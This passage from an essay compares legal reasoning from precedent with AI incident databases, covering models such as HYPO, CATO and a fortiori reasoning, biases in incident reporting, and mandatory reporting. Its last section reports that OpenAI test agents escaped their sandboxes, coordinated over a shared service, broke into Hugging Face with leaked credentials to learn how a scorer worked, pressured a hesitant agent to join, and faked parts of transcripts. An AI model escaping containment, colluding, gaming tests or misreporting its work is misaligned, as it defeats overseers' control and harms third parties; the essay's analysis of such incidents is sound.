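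Goodman's problem remains, because a model could propose endless features, so someone has to tell it what the comparison is for. Mengesha and colleagues leave that to the analyst, with help from the results. In their example, a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance would produce few full matches but many partial ones, such as adults who died in the same way or people who survived an attempt. A high proportion of partial matches suggests that the question is too narrow, and the analyst can widen it. But whether age should count depends on whether the analyst is concerned with protecting children or with the safety of chatbots in general, which can't be determined from the matches.

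Features that a model proposes after an incident are also easy to abuse. In the earlier example, four of the 16 predicates are true of A but not of B, and the same holds for any other pair. Real reports contain far more such differences. A company that wanted a low severity rating could keep asking the model for differences until it had one from every serious past case, and each difference might be real.

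Researchers could guard against this by choosing the features before the new incident happens. They could have a model propose features from the records up to a certain date, then test whether a search using them predicts human severity ratings for later incidents better than the existing taxonomy does. The test would expose features that only seem relevant in hindsight, but it would miss a feature like reasonable steps, which made no difference in any of the cases available for testing.

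## How courts reason from precedent without measuring distance

Lawyers often defend the doctrine of precedent with the maxim "treat like cases alike". The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this maxim "an empty form" in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Any two people resemble each other in some ways and differ in others, so the maxim gives no guidance until someone settles which resemblances matter. In Hart's example, a murder law is unjust if it treats the insane like the sane, but not if it treats red-haired killers like everyone else.

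Hart thought that when a judge only has to apply a law, the law determines which cases are alike. Everyone who has done what the murder law forbids is alike for its purposes. But a law can't determine whether it is just, and people with different moral outlooks may never agree on that. The law's purpose sometimes helps. For instance, a scheme for relieving poverty should compare claimants by need.

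In SHYSTER, the expert's questions and the program's weights determine which cases count as alike, and so fill Hart's empty form. But the program adds up all the differences between two cases, so a difference increases the distance between them even when it strengthens the new case for the side that won the earlier one. A lawyer would see no reason in such a difference to depart from the precedent.

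### Rules, analogies and reasons

A precedent binds a later court only if the two cases are the same in the respects that matter, and legal theorists disagree about what that means. Grant Lamond, who holds one of the rival views, reviews them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. In his main example, a trustee wrongfully transfers property to someone who pays nothing for it and doesn't know the transfer is wrongful. A court orders the recipient to return the property to the trust.

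According to Larry Alexander, Frederick Schauer and Joseph Raz, among others, the court has made a rule that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must return it. Later courts apply the rule much as they would a statute, however different the other facts are. This approach would have avoided SHYSTER's mistake about the careful juke-box company. If the careful tavern owner's victory had created a rule that nobody who takes reasonable steps authorizes an infringement, the company would have won too.

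The rule account has trouble explaining how courts distinguish cases. Suppose that another recipient also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. A court may let her keep the property, even though her case meets every condition of the rule. Raz answers that later courts may narrow a rule, as long as the narrower version still gives the original result in the original case. Schauer argues for a presumption against such exceptions. Alexander takes the stricter view that a court must apply the rule unless it has the power to overrule it. Lamond objects that courts in practice recognise no presumption against exceptions. He also finds it odd, if precedents are rules, that a lower court may narrow a higher court's rule that it has no power to overrule.

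Other writers think that courts compare cases directly. Edward Levi, who traced the history of the product cases, described legal reasoning as reasoning by example. Stevens (2016), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, contrasts theories based on rules, which he rejects as "untenable", with theories based on analogy. The analogy account sounds most like a nearest-case search, because analogies can be close or remote. For example, if the law lets people consent to a tattoo, that is a strong argument for letting them consent to a decorative branding.

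How close an analogy is depends on the legal question and on the reason for the earlier decision. Lamond points out that a knife is like a gun if the question concerns weapons, and like a teaspoon if it concerns cutlery. He also gives the example of duress, which English law does not accept as a defence to murder. If courts exclude the defence because deliberate killing is unlike any other crime, the exclusion doesn't extend to maiming someone under duress, even though the two cases may look very similar.

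Analogies also don't bind a court, which must either follow or distinguish a precedent but only has to weigh an analogy with its other reasons. Lamond (2014), in *Analogical Reasoning in the Common Law*, adds that analogies from a different legal doctrine are the most open to sceptical attack and should play a smaller role than they often do.

Lamond himself regards a precedent as a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. In the trust case, the recipient's good faith was a reason to let her keep the property, but the court found other reasons outweighed it. A later court can't excuse another recipient simply for acting in good faith, because that would imply the first court was wrong. But it can excuse the recipient who took out the loan, because the first court never had to weigh that fact.

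Not every new fact is enough, though. If the first gift was jewellery and the second is land, the court has to explain why a gift of land gives the recipient a better argument. Alexander doubts that courts can generally make such comparisons.

### Repeating a wrong decision

Common-law courts must often follow a precedent even if they think it was wrong. Lamond agrees with sceptics that likeness alone cannot justify this. If a court was too generous or too harsh to one litigant, that is no reason to treat the next one the same way. But he thinks equality does matter when the law leaves more than one acceptable answer. For instance, when someone innocently buys stolen goods, both the buyer and the original owner have a good claim. Once a court has chosen between them, it would be unfair to decide the next such case differently.

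Lamond also rejects the argument that courts should follow their past decisions because people expect them to. A company that orders stationery from a supplier in January does not owe the supplier another order in June. People are entitled to expect consistency from courts only if there is already a good reason for courts to be consistent, so the expectation can't supply that reason. He thinks predictability is a better argument, because people can plan around settled law even if it is imperfect. Alexander is more sceptical and questions whether a principle that judges draw from partly mistaken decisions should carry any weight in a new case.

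This limits the fairness argument that Tyree and his colleagues gave for following the nearest case. *Salemi*, the decision against the Italian who had overstayed his permit, is widely doubted. If Popple's expert added it to SHYSTER's past cases, the program could predict the same result for the next similar applicant. An Australian lower court might have to reach that result too, but only because of the High Court's authority, which no label in an incident database has.

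### Arguing both sides with factors

Ashley's program HYPO deals with trade secret disputes, in which one company accuses another of misusing its confidential information. HYPO describes each dispute by its factors, which are facts that favour one side, and uses no numerical weights. Ashley called the factors dimensions because some come in degrees, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret.

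CATO, a later program by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, uses a fixed list of 26 factors. Thirteen favour the plaintiff, such as the defendant having signed a nondisclosure agreement, and 13 favour the defendant, such as a competitor having been able to learn the information by reverse-engineering the product. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) reproduces the list.

Consider a dispute with two factors on each side. The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement and the plaintiff took security measures, but the plaintiff also revealed the information in negotiations, and competitors could have reverse-engineered the product. The two sides might argue as follows:

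- The plaintiff cites a case that an earlier plaintiff won, with an agreement and security measures, despite having revealed its information in negotiations.
- The defendant distinguishes that case, because nobody could have reverse-engineered the product in it. The defendant then cites a counterexample, in which a plaintiff lost after revealing information about a product that was easy to reverse-engineer.
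- The plaintiff distinguishes the counterexample, because it involved neither an agreement nor security measures.

HYPO treats one past case as closer to a new dispute than another only if it shares every factor the other shares with the dispute, plus at least one more. Suppose a dispute has four factors. The plaintiff cites a past case that shares three of them, and the defendant cites one that shares two, including reverse engineering, which the plaintiff's case lacks. Neither case is closer, so HYPO presents both arguments. A distance measure with equal weights would choose the plaintiff's case because it differs from the dispute on one factor instead of two. If the defendant found a past case with all four factors that the defense had won, HYPO would rank it above both.

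*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a distinction, based on CATO, as a difference between two cases that weakens the comparison. Either the new case lacks a factor that favoured the earlier winner, or it has an extra factor that favours the earlier loser. An extra factor for the earlier winner, or the absence of one that favoured the loser, is no reason to depart from the precedent.

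CATO also links factors to broader legal concerns, so lawyers can argue about how much a distinction matters. Suppose the earlier plaintiff took security measures and the new one did not. The new plaintiff could downplay this difference by pointing to a nondisclosure agreement, which is also evidence of an effort to keep the information secret. If the new plaintiff has no such evidence, the defendant can emphasise the distinction. Zhang, Gray and colleagues call a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't downplay it.

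### When a precedent binds

HYPO and CATO produce arguments but do not determine which side must win. The *a fortiori* model (Latin for "with stronger reason"), also called the result model, identifies the cases in which a precedent settles the result. According to *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a precedent forces the same result if every difference between the two cases makes the new one at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one.

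Suppose that a plaintiff won a case with a set of factors P in its favour and a set D against it. In the new case, the corresponding sets are P′ and D′. The precedent binds if

P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D

This means the new plaintiff has at least the factors that helped the first plaintiff, and the new defendant has no factors beyond those the first defendant had. The table shows how this applies when the first plaintiff won with one factor, p1, against two defence factors, d1 and d2.

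| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Differences from the precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | p1 | d1, d2 | – | Plaintiff won |
| New case A | p1, p2, p3 | None | 4 | Plaintiff must win |
| New case B | p1 | d1, d2, d3 | 1 | Court may decide either way |

Case A differs from the precedent in four respects, but all of them help the plaintiff, so the precedent binds. Case B differs only in d3, which helps the defendant, and the first court never considered whether p1 could outweigh all three defence factors. The plaintiff in case B may still win, but the precedent doesn't require it.

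Better weights would not remove this contrast. If the plaintiff had won case B first and the dispute with only d1 and d2 came up later, case B would bind, because the new defendant would have a weaker defense without d3. The distance between the two cases is the weight of d3 in either order, but the precedent binds in only one order.

Ignoring direction can also produce the wrong result. Suppose a second precedent in which the defendant won with d1 against p2 and p3. It is compatible with the first because the plaintiff in the second did not have p1. Case A differs from the second precedent only on p1 and d1. With equal weights, the second precedent is therefore the nearest case, at distance two, and a nearest-case program would predict a win for the defendant. But the first precedent, at distance four, requires a win for the plaintiff.

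In *Jain*, the dispute over music in a tavern, none of the three nearest cases binds the court. Inciting an infringement and having reason to expect it each favour a finding that the accused authorized it. The tavern owner did not incite the infringement, so the argument for authorization is weaker than in *Bradford* and *Mellor*, where it succeeded. But he had reason to expect the infringement, so his defence is weaker than the one that succeeded in *Ciryl*. These precedents leave the court free to decide whether knowledge matters more than incitement, which was already fixed by SHYSTER's weights.

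The *a fortiori* model can also solve the earlier problem of AI agents that delete or email a company's files, which no single set of weights could solve. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) allows attributes whose values can't be ranked against each other. We can treat deleting and emailing as two such values, and let confidentiality and the lack of a backup each favour a rating of "serious".

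Deleting confidential files without a backup is then at least as serious as case 2, the past deletion without a backup, so it must be rated "serious". Emailing confidential files that had no backup is at least as serious as case 3, the past email of confidential files, so it must be rated "serious" too. Both ratings are right. But a deletion can never be a precedent for an email, so each kind of failure needs its own past cases.

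### Priorities between reasons

The *a fortiori* model uses only the facts and the result of a precedent. The American philosopher John Horty, building on Lamond's view of precedent, developed a "reason model" that also uses the court's explanation.

Suppose factors p1 and p2 favoured the plaintiff, factors d1 and d2 favoured the defendant, and the court ruled for the plaintiff because of p1 alone. Under the *a fortiori* model, this decision binds only if a later plaintiff has both p1 and p2. Under the reason model, the court has given p1 priority over d1 and d2 together, so a later plaintiff with only p1 must win against d1, d2 or both.

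In a later case, the defendant has d1, d2 and a new factor, d3, against p1. The court may rule for the defendant because of d3, which gives d3 priority over p1. But it may not give d1 as its reason, because the first court gave p1 priority over d1. Lamond makes this point about the trust case, where the recipient's good faith could not justify a different result because the first court had already weighed it. The second decision also binds later courts, so if the next dispute has only p1 on one side and d3 on the other, the defendant must win.

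These priorities partly replace weights, but they come from courts and cover only the conflicts that courts have decided. No court has yet compared d3 with p1 and p2 together, so the model leaves that comparison open. With numerical weights, adding them up would settle it.

Horty also proved, in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), that the reason model allows exactly the same decisions as a model in which courts make rules that later courts may narrow under Raz's conditions. The dispute between rules and reasons is therefore partly about how to describe what courts do. But a strict view like Alexander's still gives different results, because it does not let courts narrow a rule to avoid applying it.

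Both of Horty's models assume that past decisions are consistent. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) points out that real case law may not be, and ranks precedents so that a court can follow the preferred one when two conflict. Precedents may conflict, for example, because a court overlooked a binding one. SHYSTER's preference for higher courts when two cases are equally near has a similar purpose.

Other researchers have added CATO's broader concerns to the *a fortiori* model. Trevor Bench-Capon objected that these versions could not account for two factors supporting the same concern with different strengths. *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint* (Prakken and van Woerkom, 2025) replies to his criticisms. The disagreement shows that strength can become an issue even in models without weights.

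### What the models need

Using any of these models requires a list of factors, the side each factor favours, and past cases with decisions worth following. Recent studies have tested how much of this can come from data or a language model.

A factor's direction is easier to specify than its weight, since a lawyer who can't quantify the weight of a nondisclosure agreement still knows which side it helps. But van Woerkom and colleagues note that the *a fortiori* model assumes a factor's direction never depends on the other factors. In an example they take from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. If two factors in an AI incident interact this way, the model could force the wrong result.

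When no expert has specified the directions, a program can estimate them. Van Woerkom and colleagues did this with logistic regression, which estimates how each attribute affects the odds of a result. They then calculated how many cases in a dataset are consistent, meaning that no other case forces the opposite result. On one dataset, their method raised this figure by as much as 36.4 per cent compared with an earlier study, so the choice of method can greatly affect how consistent a dataset appears.

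They also applied the model to records of 5,873 people from the controversy over COMPAS, a program that American authorities use to predict reoffending. The attributes included age, sex and the number of earlier offences, and the result was whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 8 per cent of the cases were consistent.

A few unusual people caused most of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. As a precedent, his case forced the same result for many people who were older and had fewer offences, but 1,765 of them did reoffend. Another was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend. Her case forced the same result for 2,296 people who did not reoffend.

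Van Woerkom and colleagues then reduced the data to age and earlier offences, and replaced the real results with the predictions of a simple risk rule. The rule predicted reoffending for everyone under 21, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using this rule guaranteed that every case was consistent, because being older or having fewer earlier offences never changes its prediction from "no" to "yes".

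Even so, the comparison illustrates their explanation well. Someone who makes many risk ratings can judge each by the same standard, but reoffending is an event, and nobody reoffends or stays out of trouble in order to follow a precedent. For AI incidents, the model therefore suits severity ratings better than predictions of whether a failure will injure someone.

But judgments can look inconsistent too. *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) examined the program's own output. Its recommendations for how closely to supervise people were highly consistent, but its risk scores were not. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to important information that COMPAS used but the dataset leaves out. They may well be right, though erratic scoring would produce the same inconsistency.

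Language models could help apply a list of factors, which involves finding the factors in a text and comparing the cases. Zhang, Gray and colleagues tested the comparison by telling models which factors were present and which side each favoured. They used 253 invented pairs of trade-secret cases for each task, with four factors in each case. All the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found every distinction in every pair. But the five reasoning models identified the complete set of significant distinctions in only 11 to 34 per cent of pairs.

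This scoring is strict because one wrong or missing distinction makes the whole answer wrong. The models also date from 2025, and current ones may do much better. But the comparison doesn't require a language model. The researchers produced the correct answers with an ordinary program that applied CATO's definitions, so a language model could find the factors and a program could then compare the cases.

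Zhang and Ashley studied whether language models represent the factors internally when they read about a dispute. They had a language model write thousands of short passages, most of them describing one of CATO's 26 factors. They then had three small open models read the passages, and trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from each model's internal activity. For all 26 factors, the classifiers' scores almost perfectly separated new passages with the factor from those without it.

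A classifier that used only words and pairs of words did almost as well, so the models could be responding to typical wording. The result doesn't show that they understand the factors as legal concepts. For example, CATO has separate factors for information that a competitor could have reverse-engineered and information that the defendant did reverse-engineer, but passages about either are likely to contain the same words. A harder test would use real judgments, in which a judge may discuss reverse engineering at length before finding that it was impossible.

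## Where incident records fail as precedents

The doctrine of precedent assumes that a judge with authority over later courts decided the earlier case and explained why. Popple notes that a precedent does not necessarily lapse with time. Incident records rarely offer an authoritative decision, an explanation of it, or lasting force, though for some purposes they don't need to.

### Few decisions and almost no reasons

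A label gives an editor's or a language model's view of what kind of event occurred, but it doesn't establish who was responsible or what anyone should do about it. A reader has to look at what happened afterwards to determine that. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines what happened after the 962 incidents that the AIID held in March 2025.

Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged reports in which a system's developer or deployer publicly responds to an incident. A full response would explain what happened, why, and what the organisation is doing to prevent a repeat. It would be the closest thing in the database to a reasoned judgment, although the organisation would be judging its own conduct. The editors had tagged 163 reports from 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official responses that the organisation had volunteered.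 The rest recorded the reactions of other people, such as victims and legislators, or quoted a spokesperson answering questions. For example, after a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model themselves.

One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within 24 hours of its launch in 2016. Another was a report about a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The organisations said they intended to learn and improve, but according to Richards and colleagues, none explained what it had learned or would do differently. Companies have not become much more forthcoming since, at least with investors. The companies involved reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and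 colleagues compared with securities filings.

News stories do report other kinds of outcome. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* collects responses by anyone, including courts and regulators, from 9,705 incident entries, each represented by one news article. Its categories include restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. It records what the press reported, not whether anyone carried out the response or it worked. Someone who copied the outcome of the nearest case could therefore copy a denial, or a promise that the company never kept.

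Who gets a response also seems to depend on things that shouldn't matter. One known organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45 per cent of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, but in only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4 per cent of the total but 29 per cent of those with a response, largely because of public outcry. Microsoft published a blog post when Tay harmed users, but opened an inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. This evidence is tentative because it rests on only 48 incidents, but it suggests that copying past responses would give the least to people who got little last time.

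Popple answers part of this well. He describes earlier statistical research on judges as "predictive not normative", and thinks that a legal expert system likewise projects past decisions forward, with no allowance for changing social attitudes. He doesn't consider this a serious limitation, because only the very best lawyers can foresee when a judge will change the law. In *Gideon v Wainwright*, one of his examples, the US Supreme Court overruled its own precedent on the right to a lawyer. A method that weighted the facts of earlier cases failed to predict the change. Another method, which modelled each judge separately, predicted it by five votes to four, though the actual decision was unanimous.

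By the same reasoning, a nearest-case search might predict quite well that a company will blame its customers. An insurer or a journalist could use that prediction, but it gives a regulator no reason to accept the excuse. Popple also quotes the legal scholar Julius Stone, who warned that judges guided by such predictions would tend to vote more consistently with their own past records. An editor who sees a suggested label beside every new report could likewise start to follow past labels more closely.

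The people who run incident databases say they are meant to help people learn rather than to deliver verdicts. Paeth and colleagues say the AIID aims to make similar incidents less likely to happen again. An engineer can learn from a record what to check, even if it doesn't establish who was at fault. But engineers also need to know why an incident happened, and news reports seldom include that. Richards and colleagues point to one exception, Carl Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture, because public investigators had examined the crash and published their findings. The AIID was inspired by aviation, where specialist teams routinely carry out such investigations.

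### Correcting a wrong label

Courts have ways of correcting their mistakes. Popple retells an example from the legal theorist Robert Moles about a British statute on injunctions in domestic violence cases. The English Court of Appeal considered the statute twice within two weeks, and all six judges agreed that the injunction should not be granted. A specially constituted court of five then decided that it should. Correction isn't guaranteed, since judges of Australia's highest court have sometimes followed decisions they believed to be wrong. But a losing party can often appeal to a higher court, whose decision lower courts must then follow.

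Editors can revise an incident label, but no higher body settles disputes about it for everyone. In one incident, hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, and the AIID lists both the hackers and the company as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues assigned such roles using the definitions in the EU's AI Act instead of the databases' labels. Neither choice binds anyone else. That is acceptable in research, because a reader can compare the two, but less reassuring if software copies a label from one record to the next.

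Suppose a database rates the seriousness of file deletions by AI agents solely on the hours of work lost, and any loss above 40 hours should count as serious. Record A (10 hours) is correctly labeled "minor" and record C (90 hours) is correctly labeled "serious", but an editor has mislabeled record B (50 hours) as "minor". Three new incidents then arrive in the order shown, and software gives each one the label of the nearest record.

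| New incident | If software copies only from A, B and C | If software also copies from earlier new incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hours lost | Nearest is B: minor (wrong) | Nearest is B: minor (wrong) |
| 72 hours lost | Nearest is C: serious | Nearest is the 60-hour incident: minor (wrong) |
| 80 hours lost | Nearest is C: serious | Nearest is the 72-hour incident: minor (wrong) |

In the last column, one editor's mistake has led to three more, including on incidents that are closer to C than to B. A vote among the three nearest records would give the same wrong labels, because the copied labels outnumber C's. Correcting B later would not help much, because the three copied labels would stay as they are, and a new incident with 65 hours lost would still get the label "minor" from the 60-hour one.

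A fairly simple remedy is for the database to note where each label came from, and for software to copy only from records that someone has rated directly. A bad label then affects only the incidents nearest to it, and once someone corrects it, the software can redo the copies. The GMF taxonomy already has some of what this requires. Paeth and colleagues explain that its annotators record their reasons and evidence, and that reviewers can later upgrade a "potential" cause to "known" or downgrade it.

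### What reaches the law reports and what reaches the news

Popple describes how the legal system filters disputes before they reach the law reports. A lawyer who sees that a client's problem is identical to a case someone has already lost will probably advise against going to court. Cost and delay deter other people, and many parties settle. Law reporters then publish only the judgments they consider significant. For any leading case, there may be many nearly identical disputes that went no further than a lawyer's office.

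This leaves mostly hard cases, in which each side had some reason to think it could win. We can learn little from them about how often people win such disputes, but they are useful to a lawyer because they tend to lie close to the line between the two results. Popple preferred real cases to exam questions for testing SHYSTER because a straightforward case would probably not have got through all the filters.

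News coverage filters incidents differently. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harm must pass through to enter an incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Differences between harms compound across the stages. If one kind of harm had a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, 53 per cent of such harms would reach the database, compared with 1.6 per cent for a kind with a 50 per cent chance at each stage.

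If an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that goes viral, the incident will probably pass all six. The researchers contrast it with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where the press doesn't publish in English. Nobody there has the resources to bring a claim, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, and none of its records contains a child's own account. It adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event to report.

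Mengesha and colleagues found only 12 AIID records for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm, but they estimate that about 4 million American conversations that year fitted the same description. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, but even with a large error, the 12 records would be a tiny and untypical sample.

Some events also appear more than once. The OECD's software processes news in four-day windows, so a follow-up article published a week later can become a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches for the same question in the OECD's monitor for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

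The interests of individual contributors also affect what the AIID records. When Richards and colleagues studied the database, 123 named people had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The researchers found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspect that the number partly reflects the interests of a few editors who submitted many of the reports.

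Which incidents get reported also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while individual failures get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, the nearest record to a common failure may date from several years ago, when that failure was still news.

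Incident databases also contain few cases in which harm was avoided. Law reports include both outcomes, so a lawyer can compare finders who won with finders who lost. The AIID includes near harms, but a company seldom tells a journalist that a permission check stopped an agent from deleting a folder. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Without such cases, it is hard to learn which difference between two events prevented the harm.

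Selection in which incidents get recorded matters when someone infers that a new incident probably has the same cause or severity as the nearest one on file. It doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a failure is possible, since one well-documented incident is enough to establish that. It also wouldn't matter if incident records had the legal force of precedents. Mengesha and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing two periods, because a bias that stays the same in both largely cancels out. A nearest-case search compares two incidents instead of two periods, so it can't use this method.

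### The same product a few months later

In *Parker*, the dispute over a lost bracelet, the court could rely on a 131-year-old decision, but AI products can change within months while keeping the same name.

Using figures from OpenAI, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable answers in about 60 per cent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025. The share fell to about 20 per cent in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and to 8 per cent from October. News stories about a bad answer in June and one in November could read almost identically, but the June answer would have been typical of the model, while the November one might have had a more specific cause, such as a very long conversation, in which models can do worse, or the user's choice of an older model.

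Similar behaviour can also have different causes in different products. In 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Richards and colleagues give overcorrection of earlier bias as a possible cause. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that xAI attributed this to a change in Grok's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot), which had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

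Gemini and Grok both introduced race where the user had not asked for it. But anyone who treated Grok's failure like Gemini's would have looked for an overcorrection, when the more urgent question was who could edit the system prompt. Two failures of the same product would make a stronger comparison, but such pairs are hard to find because companies rarely publish the cause of a failure.

A system can even change during an incident. Paeth and colleagues mention, as a difficulty for the GMF taxonomy, that when an incident lasts for months, the developer may release new versions or add safeguards, and each may bring new causes of failure. A single set of labels then describes several systems.

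One answer is to record the system's version and give older incidents less weight. SHYSTER used a case's year only to choose between equally near results, which is sensible for law but probably too little for AI. Some lessons last longer than others, though. The loss of William Baude's lecture notes may be weak evidence of how the next version of Claude will interpret an editing request, but it remains good evidence that an agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones, whichever model is running it.

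### When an earlier incident was a warning

An exact repeat is the easiest case for a nearest-case program. The distance is zero, so the new incident gets the old result. But people often judge a repeat more harshly, because whoever was responsible had been warned.

When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one news report noted that it was the third such car reported to have hit a parked emergency vehicle, and asked why Tesla was allowed to offer a system the company described as unfinished. Richards and colleagues contrast this with the more usual reaction to automated car crashes, which is to blame the driver. They also found that Detroit's police announced changes to their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. By the third arrest, the police knew what could go wrong, even though that arrest may have looked much like the first.

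Adding notice to the list of attributes, much as Popple's copyright list includes knowledge, may not solve the problem. Suppose the first crash led to no action against the manufacturer, and the next crash differs only in that the manufacturer now had notice. The first crash may well still be the nearest case, so the program again recommends no action. The *a fortiori* model does better because notice counts against the manufacturer, so the lenient result no longer binds. But the model still can't determine what the stricter response should be.

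Whether an earlier incident gave notice of a risk also depends on the company. Tesla would know about its own earlier crashes, while a small company new to using an AI agent may never have heard of a similar failure elsewhere. Once an incident is in a public database, other developers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the next one. The record is then evidence of what people could have known, even if no one treats its label as a decision.

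To make incident records useful as precedents, editors need to preserve the sequence of events. A record that combines repeats of one failure should still show when each event happened and when the company learned of it. Two earlier crashes don't make a third any worse for its victims, so an editor could reasonably give all three the same severity rating even if a regulator should respond to them differently.

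### What mandatory reports would repair

Mandatory reports with a root-cause analysis would help most where systems change. If a report gave the model's version, its instructions and a log of its actions, someone searching the records could distinguish a failure like Grok's from one like Gemini's. Dated reports would also show what a company knew before a similar incident happened again. But people outside the authorities could use the reports as past cases only if the reports were public, or at least open to researchers.

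Investigators would also need time. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death, and fifteen days in most other cases. Few investigators could establish the cause of a complicated failure in two days, so a useful record would need a later update. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and deployers keep the detailed evidence and make it available to investigators on request.

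Companies don't always know what happened. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even under mandatory reporting, because logs may be incomplete or destroyed. It can also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

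Disclosure rules in other fields have had mixed results. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite studies that associated companies' cybersecurity warnings to investors with later breaches. That link weakened after the US securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to warn of cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Outsiders can count and check the facts in a safety record, but almost any company can issue a general warning. A reporting law for AI would probably produce better records if it required logs and version numbers rather than a description of "lessons learned".

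Mandatory reporting would make the selection of incidents less dependent on journalists, but only for harms that the law covers and someone notices. It would do little for people who don't know that an unfair credit score has affected them, or for a child who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot.

They also wouldn't turn records into decisions. A company's root-cause report is one party's account of its own failure. An independent investigator's report would be more reliable, but explaining why Claude deleted Baude's notes wouldn't settle whether an agent should have to ask before deleting anything. To settle that, a regulator would have to decide individual incidents, publish its reasons and let companies and victims appeal.

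## A new incident judged by nearest case and by written definition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), which makes it a hard test for a method that relies on precedents. But it is unusually well documented. Outside investigators have read the agents' reasoning, California officials have considered whether the state's AI law covers the event, and the state has sued.

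### The break-in

There are two main accounts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers May to July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the week of the attack. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and some tasks were impossible. To see what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to reach the internet or the other agents.

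On 8 July an agent stuck on its task left a request for help in a service the agents shared for installing software. Other agents found it and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

By then, many of the agents had their flags. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped that other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked whether agents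 had used the intended flaw, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognised that this was outside their task. One hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part.

In both accounts the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but the accounts differ slightly on why. OpenAI says a primary reason was to look up solutions online, while METR concludes that the agents were trying mainly to understand the scorer and less to steal answers.

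METR's evidence has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them. They found that agents had faked small parts of about 7 per cent of these transcripts, and they can't rule out more extensive faking that was harder to detect. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

### Four past cases

The nearest-case method needs past cases that point to different conclusions. These four do:

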